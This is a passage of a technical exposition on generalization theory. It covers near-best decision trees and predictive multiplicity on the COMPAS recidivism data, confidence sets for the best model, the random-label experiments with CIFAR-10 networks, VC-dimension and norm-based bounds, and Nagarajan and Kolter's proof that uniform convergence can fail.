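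With k = 4.5 billion, n = 6,907 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 4.3 points. The unseparated set therefore extends 8.7 points above the lowest empirical risk, which is about 600 additional mistakes. The one-point tolerance allows 69. The county would need records on about 520,000 people for the union bound to justify a tolerance of one point.

An error in the count would change the half-width only slightly. Hu and colleagues give 9 × 10²⁰ trees for ten features and four levels, and Xin and colleagues repeat the figure. It is too high because the formula behind it counts 2ⁿ new groups from n splits instead of 2n. The correct number is 5.6 × 10¹³. With twelve features, four levels and predictions in the leaves, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ trees, and the half-width is 6.0 points. Even if we include every possible rule on the 320 profiles, the half-width is only 12.8 points.

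Much of the 8.7 points is slack in the bound. Trees with three levels can shatter the eight combinations of sex, being under 26 and having more than three prior offences. A class of 4.5 billion models cannot shatter more than 32 profiles, so the VC dimension is between 8 and 32. With eight shattered profiles, the minimax lower bound from the hospital example gives an unavoidable expected excess risk of 0.6 points on the hardest source.

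Comparing models person by person gives tighter limits, as it did for the medical-image networks. We can apply Bernstein's inequality to the difference between the best-fitting tree and each of the others, with a union bound over all 4.5 billion comparisons. A tree that disagrees with the best-fitting tree on 17 percent of people is then ruled out if its error on the sample is 3.7 percentage points higher, and one that disagrees on 5 percent is ruled out if its error is 2.0 points higher. These limits are well below 8.7 points but still above one point.

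### Confidence sets for the best tree

A 95 percent confidence set for the tree with the lowest true risk is constructed to contain that tree in at least 95 percent of samples. *Valid Inference for Machine Learning Model Parameters* (Dey and Williams, 2023) proves that the unseparated set, with its tolerance of two half-widths, is such a confidence set.

Their theorem requires uniform convergence only for the source that produced the data, so the necessary tolerance may be much smaller than a worst-case bound suggests. Since nobody knows the source, they use bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing one, to estimate how the sets vary. This lets them assign an approximate level of confidence to any region of possible models.

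Much of the width comes from measuring the tolerance from the lowest empirical risk. Among billions of trees, the one that fits best probably has a lower empirical risk than its true risk. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead measure from a reference model fixed in advance, such as a decision rule already in use.

A fixed reference makes the union bound unnecessary. Let r be the reference tree and b the tree with the lowest true risk. We don't know which tree b is, but it does not depend on the sample, so the comparison involves only two fixed trees. Hoeffding's inequality for the difference between them gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

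Rₙ(b) ≤ Rₙ(r) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

For 6,907 people the last term is 2.9 points. The trees whose sample error exceeds r's by at most 2.9 points therefore form a 95 percent confidence set for b, however many trees there are. If r and b disagree on no more than a quarter of people, a normal approximation reduces the 2.9 points to about one, which would justify the analyst's usual tolerance if it were measured from such a reference. A poor reference, however, makes the set large. An analyst who has no suitable rule in advance could choose r using half the records and construct the set from the other half, which raises the tolerance to 4.2 points.

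The method used for the medical-image networks, non-overlapping Clopper–Pearson intervals (Paes and colleagues, 2023), gives a tolerance of 2.2 percentage points for 6,907 people and an error rate of one third. But the intervals are valid only if the trees were built without data from these people.

| How to set the tolerance | Measured from | Width in points | Guaranteed to contain the best tree in 95% of samples? |
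|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's choice | lowest empirical risk | 1.0 | no |
| Non-overlapping intervals | lowest empirical risk | 2.2 | no, if the trees were fitted to the same people |
| Hoeffding's inequality | reference fixed in advance | 2.9 | yes |
| Hoeffding's inequality, on half the records | reference chosen on the other half | 4.2 | yes |
| Union bound over 4.5 billion trees | lowest empirical risk | 8.7 | yes |

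The argument with a fixed reference works for any tree that does not depend on the sample, not just the best one. Fisher and colleagues study how much a good model can rely on a given feature. They measure reliance by scrambling the feature and dividing the new expected loss by the old one, so a value of 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles. Among all models that are near-best in the population, the one that relies most on the feature does not depend on the sample either, so a slightly widened set of near-best models computed from the sample will probably contain it. Some of their finite-sample bounds therefore need no limit on the complexity of the model class. When they applied the method to Broward County records, with the COMPAS score as the outcome, they concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score.

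A confidence set for the best tree may leave out the second-best. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* sets a more demanding goal, a set that contains every model that is near-best in the population. The proof has to cover all of these models at once, but not the poor ones. If a million of the 4.5 billion trees were near-best, a one-sided Hoeffding margin would be 3.5 points instead of 4.3. In practice nobody knows how many trees are near-best, so an analyst may have to use the size of the whole class.

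### How label noise enlarges near-best sets

Xin and colleagues also studied Congressional Voting Records, a data set of only 435 members of Congress, where trees predict each member's party from their votes. This data set has one near-best tree with a tolerance of 15 percent, whereas COMPAS has 265,000 with a tolerance of 10 percent. A small sample is therefore not enough to produce a large near-best set. Votes predict party well, but age and criminal record predict reoffending poorly.

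Part of the contrast arises because the tolerance is a percentage of the objective. If the best tree for Congress had an objective of 0.06, a 15 percent tolerance would be 0.009, which is less than the penalty for one leaf. For COMPAS, a 10 percent tolerance is almost 0.04.

Label noise also has a direct effect on the size of a near-best set. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model with true risk R has a new risk of

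ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R.

The difference in risk between two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If a quarter of the labels flip (ρ = 0.25), two trees with true risks of 10 and 12 percent have risks of 30 and 31 percent. The trees still disagree on the same people, but the difference in risk is half as large, so the formula for paired comparisons gives a sample size four times as large.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer route that includes the analyst's decisions. Noise raises the variance of the loss, which makes models do worse on new data than on the training data. Analysts notice this in validation and switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share is near-best. When the researchers flipped up to 25 percent of the labels in four data sets, including COMPAS, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew,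 and the tree depth with the best validation results fell. They observed the larger share of near-best models in simpler classes on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

This share is called the Rashomon ratio. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, point out that it depends on the data set, unlike the VC dimension. On all 52 data sets they examined, enlarging the class first reduced the error while the ratio stayed about the same or grew, and then the error hardly changed while the ratio fell. But a larger ratio does not have to mean more near-best models. Going from four levels to three reduces the number of possible COMPAS trees from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 4.5 billion, so the near-best trees could become a larger share and still be far fewer.

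Pattern diversity, a second measure in the 2023 paper, provides better evidence that noise makes models harder to tell apart. It is the average number of people on whom two distinct sets of near-best predictions differ. It tends to rise with noise even if the analyst keeps the same class of models.

Rudin reports that when her team tried to predict manhole fires in New York from very noisy maintenance records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. She contrasts such problems with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that many models can also do well without noise if the classes lie far apart, and that it is easy to construct data for which the set of near-best models is extremely small.

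### What more data would settle

Parikh divides the causes of multiplicity into three groups. Statistical causes are limited samples and noise, and their effect disappears as n grows. Structural causes, such as unrecorded variables and optimisation problems with several separate solutions, persist at any sample size. Procedural causes are the analyst's choices, such as stopping training early or restricting the model class.

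Whether data can tell two trees apart depends on whether their true risks are equal. If the risks differ, even by 0.1 points, a large enough sample will rank the trees, whatever the reason both were on the list. Models are therefore not indistinguishable just because they are separate solutions to the same optimisation problem.

If two trees have the same true risk, no amount of data will show that one is better. Their risks can be equal because they are the same rule written differently. A tree that splits everyone by sex and then by age makes the same predictions as one that splits by age and then by sex, provided the leaves match. TreeFARMS lists both, so the number of trees on its list is larger than the number of different rules.

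Models can also make different predictions and have exactly the same risk. Marx and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and 100 people, 25 for each combination. The label is positive if exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but four different linear classifiers each get three right, so each errs on 25 percent of the people. Any two of them disagree on half of the people. If the population has the same proportions, more data would not break the tie. A decision tree with two levels makes no mistakes, so the tie exists only because the analyst considered only linear classifiers, a cause that Parikh would call procedural.

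Unrecorded variables, by contrast, act like label noise. Two people with the same twelve features may have different outcomes because only one of them finds a job. More records with the same features would eventually identify the best tree, but making that tree more accurate would require recording new features.

A near-best set defined by a fixed tolerance stays large even with unlimited data. As n grows, the set of trees within one point of the lowest empirical risk approaches the set within one point of the lowest true risk. Parikh defines the Rashomon set by a fixed tolerance but also writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data. These are consistent only if the tolerance shrinks as n grows, as a width derived from a uniform bound does. Otherwise the set still includes many trees known from the data to be worse than the best one.

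### Consequences for individual defendants

Marx and colleagues measured how much individual predictions depend on the choice among near-best models. They used linear classifiers and a version of the COMPAS data with 5,380 examples, balanced so that half were of people who had reoffended. The best classifier erred on 32.7 percent of the training data. For each person, they searched for the most accurate classifier that reversed the best classifier's prediction. If its error rate was at most one percentage point higher than the best classifier's, they counted that person's prediction as ambiguous.

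Forty-four percent of predictions were ambiguous, meaning that at least one classifier within the tolerance reversed them. No single classifier reversed all of these, but one reversed 17 percent of all predictions. Across eight data sets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white defendants.

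An informal search would have missed most of this ambiguity. When the researchers trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent. When they also looked for the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, 102 classifiers remained within one point of the best on both criteria.

The classifier that reversed 17 percent of predictions erred on 34.5 percent of the test data, compared with 33.4 percent for the best-fitting one, and the two disagreed on 15.1 percent. On about 1,080 test cases, the first classifier made 12 more mistakes than the second, among 162 disagreements. McNemar's test gives z = 0.9, far from significant. If the true difference is 1.1 points, detecting it reliably would take about 9,800 people, more than the whole Broward County data set contains. This limit comes from the amount of data,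 not from a loose bound. A tolerance based on the 1971 inequality would be useless, though, because with 18 features and about 4,300 training cases it would exceed 100 points and admit every linear classifier.

Widening the tolerance can raise ambiguity but not lower it, so 44 percent is not an upper limit. But some of the classifiers within one point of the best may be demonstrably worse than it, and excluding them could lower the figure. Ambiguity measures how many predictions depend on the choice of model under a given tolerance, and that tolerance needs a justification.

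*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends ambiguity to models that predict probabilities, and finds that it varies considerably with the performance measure used to define which models are near-best. For models predicting the risk of rearrest, ambiguity was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people.

A long list of near-best models may still give most people the same prediction. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more with one another. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing near-best models,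 finds that COMPAS trees that did well on the training data did not always do well on the test data, and that trees with few leaves could match more complex ones.

The outcomes of other people with the same profile are the only evidence about a defendant that does not depend on the choice of tree. Suppose 30 of 50 such people reoffended. A 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 46 to 74 percent, so the data do not show whether most people with this profile reoffend. A tree gives a definite answer because it groups them with people whose profiles differ, and the near-best trees can group them with different people.

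## An image network that can fit random labels

Networks that recognise images often have many more weights than training images. The class of such networks has a VC dimension so large that the bounds used so far cannot separate any two of its members, yet trained networks differ widely in their true risk. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training the same networks once on correct labels and once on random ones.

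### The experiment

The experiments used the 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. The other two were plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three such layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Stochastic gradient descent trained all four networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of images.

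In the random-label runs, the researchers replaced every training label with a random class and kept all other settings the same. The table shows the error rates without regularisation, which is normally used to reduce overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
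| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Their test error was about 90 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95 percent of 1.28 million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

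Regularisation lowered the test error, but the networks did far better than guessing without it. Training Inception on randomly cropped images with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced its test error on CIFAR-10 from 14.3 to 11.0 percent. On ImageNet, the error was 40 percent without any regularisation and 22 percent with all of it, compared with 99.9 percent for guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels. However, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

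### Why a uniform bound cannot separate these networks

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, and the networks fitted every such training set perfectly. This shows how wide a uniform bound has to be. Suppose half of the 50,000 labels are wrong. Treat the 25,000 correctly labelled images as the sample and the other 25,000 as a ghost sample, like the one in the proof for cut-offs. Judged by the true labels, a network that fits all the given labels has an error rate of 0 on the sample and 1 on the ghost sample. Its true risk is a single number, so it must be at least 0.5 away from one of these two rates.

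Both halves are random draws from the same source, so a half-width that holds with 95 percent confidence would hold for both halves in at least 90 percent of cases. If other sets of 50,000 images are as easy to fit as this one, no half-width below 50 percentage points can be valid for 25,000 images. Twice the half-width is then at least 100 percentage points, so the unseparated set contains every network in the class. A better proof could not change this, because the class contains networks with gaps that large.

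The largest gap can be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on n different images if it has 2n weights plus one for each input. The network first reduces each image to a single number, which puts the images in order. Each hidden unit becomes active just before one image in that order, so we can choose its weight to give that image its assigned label without changing the outputs for earlier images. Cropped CIFAR-10 images have 2,352 inputs, so a two-layer network of this kind with as many weights as the three-layer network can fit any labels on about 866,000 images.

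Suppose the source draws at random from an archive of 866,000 images. For any sample of 50,000, the class contains a network that classifies every image in the sample correctly and every other image in the archive incorrectly. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is at least 0.94. Empirical risk minimisation could return either this network or a good one, since both fit the sample perfectly.

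### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W L log W. It also constructs networks whose VC dimension is of order W L log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because a single weight can store several labels in its binary digits. In the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, the first layer selects one of these weights and the later layers read out the digit that corresponds to the input. In a network with eight layers and 1,735,178 weights, about 1.54 million weights can store 13 labels each, so the VC dimension is at least 20 million. That is 400 times the number of training images, which is 50,000.

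That network needs about 1.5 million inputs, so it is not one of the networks in the experiment. If we consider a single yes-or-no output, the explicit version of the upper bound gives d ≤ 116 million for the network with three hidden layers, so d/n is at most about 2,300.

Because the network fit random labels, d/n is probably at least about 0.5. If we group the ten image classes into two sets of five, the random labels become random yes-or-no labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a model class with d below 24,700 can produce fewer than 1 percent of the possible yes-or-no labellings of 50,000 images, so it would have less than a 1 percent chance of fitting a random one.

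Once d reaches 2n, the 1971 inequality gives a half-width of 3.3, although no gap can exceed 1. For a VC dimension of 20 million, the half-width falls below 1 only with about 875 million images. Much of that number comes from the inequality being loose, but the lower bound of (1 − n/d)/2 from the hospital example still applies. With d = 400n, it puts the expected excess risk on the hardest source at no less than about 0.499.

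### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A bound is vacuous if it excludes no possible error rate. Some authors also call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, which would be 90 percent error on CIFAR-10.

A vacuous bound gives no information about the trained network, so it does not predict that the network will fail. Inception had zero training error with both true and random labels. The VC bound depends only on the training error, the class and the sample size, so it is the same in both cases, but the test error was 14 percent with true labels and 90 percent with random ones. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, write that classes whose VC dimension is far above the sample size "do not admit non-vacuous finite-sample control". This is correct for a guarantee that covers the whole class on every source, but it does not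 apply to one trained network tested on a set of new images.

For one network, Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 fresh test images give a 95 percent confidence interval with a half-width of 1.4 percentage points. The calculation does not use the VC dimension, because the test images played no part in choosing the network. Inception's true risk is therefore between about 12.9 and 15.6 percent. For two networks at once, the half-width is 1.5 points, so a difference of 3 points is enough to rank them, and Inception and AlexNet differ by almost 10.

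The two plain networks differ by 1.9 points, or 188 images, but a paired comparison separates them too. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 5,000 images, and McNemar's test would give z = 2.7. If they tend to misclassify the same images, as networks usually do, z is larger.

Some differences in the experiment are too small for even this test to detect. With random cropping, Inception made 26 more mistakes with weight decay than without it. That difference would be significant only if there were at most about 175 images that one network got right and the other got wrong. Two networks with error rates of 11 percent probably differ on more images than that, so the results do not show whether weight decay helped or hurt here.

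The CIFAR-10 test images were not strictly fresh either, but the models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed on new test images that Recht and colleagues collected.

### Smaller classes: norms and margins

A test set measures a network's error but doesn't explain why training on true labels produced a good network. To explain this, researchers have tried to replace the class of all possible networks with a smaller one that still contains the networks training finds.

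One approach uses the size of the weights and the margin, which for a linear classifier is the distance between its boundary and the nearest example. A classical theorem about the perceptron, an early algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, shows why margins can help. Suppose all examples lie within a distance R of the origin, and some linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar show that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes before it classifies every example correctly. If γ is a tenth of R, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of features.

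For a network with several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Doubling the weights and intercepts of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Bounds therefore compare the margin with a norm, a measure of the size of the weights. One such measure is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The path norm instead multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results.

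Unlike the VC dimension, the norm of the weights can differ between two networks that both fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with linear models that have more weights than training examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and stochastic gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. A model that fits the training data but gives random labels to the test images has a much larger norm.

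But a smaller norm does not always mean a lower error. When Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to the MNIST digits, it had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 percent. After they preprocessed the images with a standard set of filters, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 percent.

The resulting bounds are usually still vacuous for deep networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) makes this point about bounds based on the VC dimension, weight norms and spectral norms.

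### Smaller classes: what training reaches

A more recent approach considers only the networks that training actually passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, organise this work around one general inequality. Up to constants, the largest gap among the visited networks is at most

√( (complexity of the visited set + its dependence on the data + log(1/δ)) / n ).

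The second term is necessary because the visited set depends on the sample. If training passed through a million settings of the weights, and these could be listed before seeing the sample, the union bound would give a half-width of only 1.3 points for 50,000 images. But when the labels are random, the visited set includes a network that has memorised them, and its gap is 90 points.

Some bounds measure the dependence with a quantity called total mutual information, I∞. The factor exp(I∞) is the most by which the dependence can raise the probability of any event that involves the sample and the visited set. If the visited set contains T networks, the union bound's chance of failure grows by at most this factor, and the half-width becomes

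ε = √( (ln(2T/δ) + I∞) / (2n) ).

In principle, this formula can give different half-widths for training on random labels and training on true labels. If someone listed a million networks before seeing the labels, the chance that any of them matched 50,000 random labels would be at most 10⁶/10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, but training finds a match almost every time. I∞ is therefore at least about 115,000 for random labels, and the half-width is above 1, as it should be. I∞ might be much smaller with true labels, and it would have to be below about 230 to give a half-width of 5 points. Nobody knows whether it is that small because, according to Leroux and colleagues, the term is essentially intractable for the training methods people use in practice.

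Many of the bounds in the survey refine the complexity term instead. One of them connects all the visited settings with the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and adds up the lengths of the lines, each raised to some power. Settings that lie close together add little to this sum. Such refinements can improve the bound only a little for a finite training run, because the logarithm of a million is only 14, and the half-width of 1.3 points was already calculated with every visited setting counted separately.

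The newest bounds avoid I∞ by assuming that training is stable. A constant β limits how much the loss of a visited network can change for each training example replaced. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected largest gap is at least 4β^(1/3). Even if β were as small as 1/50,000, the bound would be at least about 11 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues objected that an older notion of stability does not depend on the labels, and the objection appears to apply to the new condition too. The condition must hold for every possible data set, including one with random labels. If we remove an image from such a set and retrain, a network that had memorised the image's random label will usually give it a different one. So β can hardly be small for a training method that memorises random labels, even when the actual labels are correct. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019, with a linear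 classifier, that using a smaller class does not always make uniform convergence bounds useful.

### How well the measures track test error

Even if a bound is vacuous, the quantity in it might still rank networks correctly, which would let us tell them apart without new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested 40 such measures on more than 10,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, including the depth and width of the network, the learning rate and the optimiser. They trained each network until its training loss reached the same threshold, then checked whether networks with a higher value of each measure also had a larger gap between training and test error.

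They scored agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A measure can score well without explaining anything. For example, one that identified only the depth of the network, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduced that measure's score to 0.11.

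Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. The product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap. Measures of sharpness did best. They describe how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

A smaller study, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018), had reported a very strong correlation between margins and the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 and a similar data set with 100 classes. It used the whole distribution of margins over the training images instead of just the smallest one. The larger study points out that the smaller study's networks did not vary in depth, that their training errors could differ widely, and that some of the measures contained numbers fitted to the networks themselves.

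An average can also hide cases in which a measure fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore examined how consistently each measure predicted the effect of a change across experimental settings. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none did so for changes in width and depth, although some were right in a large share of the settings. According to *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), the fractal dimension of the training path correlates positively with the gap, but the ordinary norm of the weights correlates more strongly in every experiment. The norm is not a reliable guide either, because its correlation with the gap is positive for predicting numbers and negative for classification.

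Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show how much some measures depend on details of training. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. With standard stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser, it was around 0.1 and went both up and down. When they reduced Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error hardly changed between the three versions.

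The problem is especially clear in networks with normalisation layers, where multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights grow exponentially under one of them. A measure based on the size of the weights would give these networks very different values, although no data could distinguish them.

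Some measures instead change too little. One measure, from a family of bounds that weight models unequally, took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. The number of parameters does not change with training, so it cannot be used to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

The choice of optimiser affects which network training finds, and Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to this choice when it changes the predictions. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the predictions and the test error stay almost the same.

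### Limits on any bound computed from the training data

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a better measure could solve the problem. They consider any formula that estimates a network's true risk from only the training set and the trained network. They prove that if the class has VC dimension d and the sample size n is at most d/2, no such formula can be accurate to within 1/8 for all sources and training methods, even when some network in the class makes no errors.

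The proof compares two situations that produce the same training set and the same network. Take d shattered images, all equally common, and a network h that fits the labels of the n images in the sample. In the first situation, h is the rule that generated all the labels, so its true risk is 0. In the second, the labels of the other images have nothing to do with h, so it is wrong on about half of them and its true risk is about (1 − n/d)/2. The formula must give the same answer in both situations, so in at least one of them it is off by

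(d − n) / (4d).

This is 1/8 when n = d/2 and almost 1/4 when d = 400n. It also applies to norm and margin bounds that use only the training set and the trained network.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a training method learns certain rules well, even a formula that also takes training into account cannot estimate the method's risk accurately on every source. In one example there are eleven possible labels, and any two of the rules considered agree on exactly 1/11 of all inputs. A method that favours some of the rules has a true risk of 0 if it picks the correct one and 10/11 if it doesn't. Some samples fit both a favoured rule and an unfavoured one, so the risk could be either value. If the rule that generates the labels is chosen at random, any estimate is off by at least 0.45 with a probability of more than 40 percent.

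These rules come from arithmetic with remainders and do not resemble photographs. Gastpar and colleagues reply that networks can represent the two-class version of them and, in some special cases, learn it. They also acknowledge that other researchers may not consider accuracy on every source important. Their theorems show that a bound that is tight for networks trained on real images has to rely on an assumption about the images or the training method, and they want researchers to state that assumption. The theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real images.

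Litman and Guo estimate the change in true risk during training without any validation data. They treat each training example in turn as a test case for an update computed from the rest of its batch. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. This does not contradict the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues, which rule out something stronger, an estimate that is close to the truth for nearly every sample on every source.

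The theorems do not cover fresh data. In the two situations from the first proof, with d = 400n, the network's true risk is either 0 or about 0.5, and it is impossible to tell which from the training set. Ten new labelled images are almost always enough to tell, because a network with a true risk of 0.5 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of classifying all ten correctly.

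## A linear classifier that predicts well although uniform convergence fails

A uniform bound over all large networks is too wide to be useful, so researchers have looked for bounds that cover only the models training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a problem where even this restriction does not help. Training finds an almost perfect classifier nearly every time, but no uniform bound of the usual kind can guarantee an error rate much below 100 percent. The main example is a linear classifier, so we can calculate everything directly.

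### A weak signal among a million noise coordinates

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples, so it points in opposite directions for the two labels. The noise coordinates are normal variables with mean zero and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal part is about 0.06 long and the noise part about 5.7.

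The classifier is linear, like the hospital's, but has no intercept. It predicts the sign of the weighted total. Its weights start at zero, and for each example, gradient descent takes one step that adds y times the input to the weights. After n steps, the signal weights are w₁ = 2nu and the noise weights are w₂ = Σ yᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise part of example i.

The total times the true label is the margin, which is positive if the prediction is correct. The signal part always adds 2nu · 2u = 4 to the margin. What the noise part adds depends on the example:

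- For a new example, the noise is independent of w₂, and two independent vectors in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular. The noise part adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1. The margin is negative only if this amount is below −4, which happens for about 0.004 percent of new examples.
- For a training example, w₂ contains the example's own noise vector. The product of that vector with itself is about 32, so the margin is about 36.
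- If we reverse the sign of a training example's noise and keep its signal and label, the 32 becomes −32 and the margin is about −28. The classifier gets all 1,000 of these reversed examples wrong.

The table compares the trained classifier with three others that we get by changing its weights.

| Weights | Margin, training examples | Margin, new examples | Margin, reversed noise | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
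| w₁ and w₂ (trained) | 36 | 4 ± 1 | −28 | 0.004% |
| −w₁ and w₂ | 28 | −4 ± 1 | −36 | 99.996% |
| w₁ only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| w₂ only | 32 | 0 ± 1 | −32 | 50% |

All four classifiers fit the training sample perfectly. The first two even have weight vectors of the same length, but the first classifies almost all new examples correctly and the second almost none. A uniform bound for all linear classifiers must therefore have a half-width of almost 1, which is unsurprising for a class with a VC dimension of about a million. The obvious remedy is to exclude classifiers that training never produces, such as the second.

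### A bound for only the models that training produces

Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest class this remedy allows. A uniform bound with 95 percent confidence may fail on 5 percent of samples, so we can choose which samples to exclude and keep only the classifiers that training produces from the rest. Removing any more would leave out a classifier that training might return, and the bound would not cover it. Nearly all the classifiers in this class have a true risk of about 0.004 percent.

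The bound still has to hold for every remaining classifier on every remaining sample. Let S be a random sample and S′ the same sample with its noise reversed. Normal noise has the same distribution after a change of sign, so S′ is as typical a sample as S. Each has at most a 5 percent chance of being exceptional, so in at least 90 percent of cases neither is. When neither is, the class contains the classifier trained on S, and the bound must hold for it on S′. This classifier has a true risk of almost 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′, so the half-width must be almost 1.

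For any single classifier, a sample as bad as S′ is extremely rare, so we could ignore it. But each classifier has a different bad sample, and together these make up nearly all samples. A uniform bound can exclude only one set of exceptional samples, the same set for all classifiers.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem holds for any confidence level of at least 75 percent, provided that D is at least of order n log n. They note that a bound with a different half-width for each classifier fails in the same way. The theorem concerns particular constructed problems, and it holds even if every classifier in the set predicts well. It therefore does not support the summary by Leroux and colleagues, who describe it as a proof that every uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise.

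The theorem is also consistent with the equivalence between finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability, which concerns a fixed class as the sample grows. Here the number of coordinates grows with n, and the signal in each example gets weaker. If we kept the million coordinates and collected many more than a million examples, uniform convergence would hold.

### Neural networks and the growth of norm-based bounds

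To test whether ordinary training has the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, and the number of training points, n, ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points are also uniformly distributed on the spheres, so they are as typical a sample as the original, but the network misclassified all of them. Around each training point, the network's decision boundary bulged far enough to include the matching point on the other sphere.

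These inputs have no separate noise coordinates and far fewer dimensions than there are training points. But according to Nagarajan and Kolter, the network misclassifies fewer of the moved points if the training set is too large for the network's width and input dimension. They also prove a version of the theorem for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, where the number of noise coordinates only has to grow like log n.

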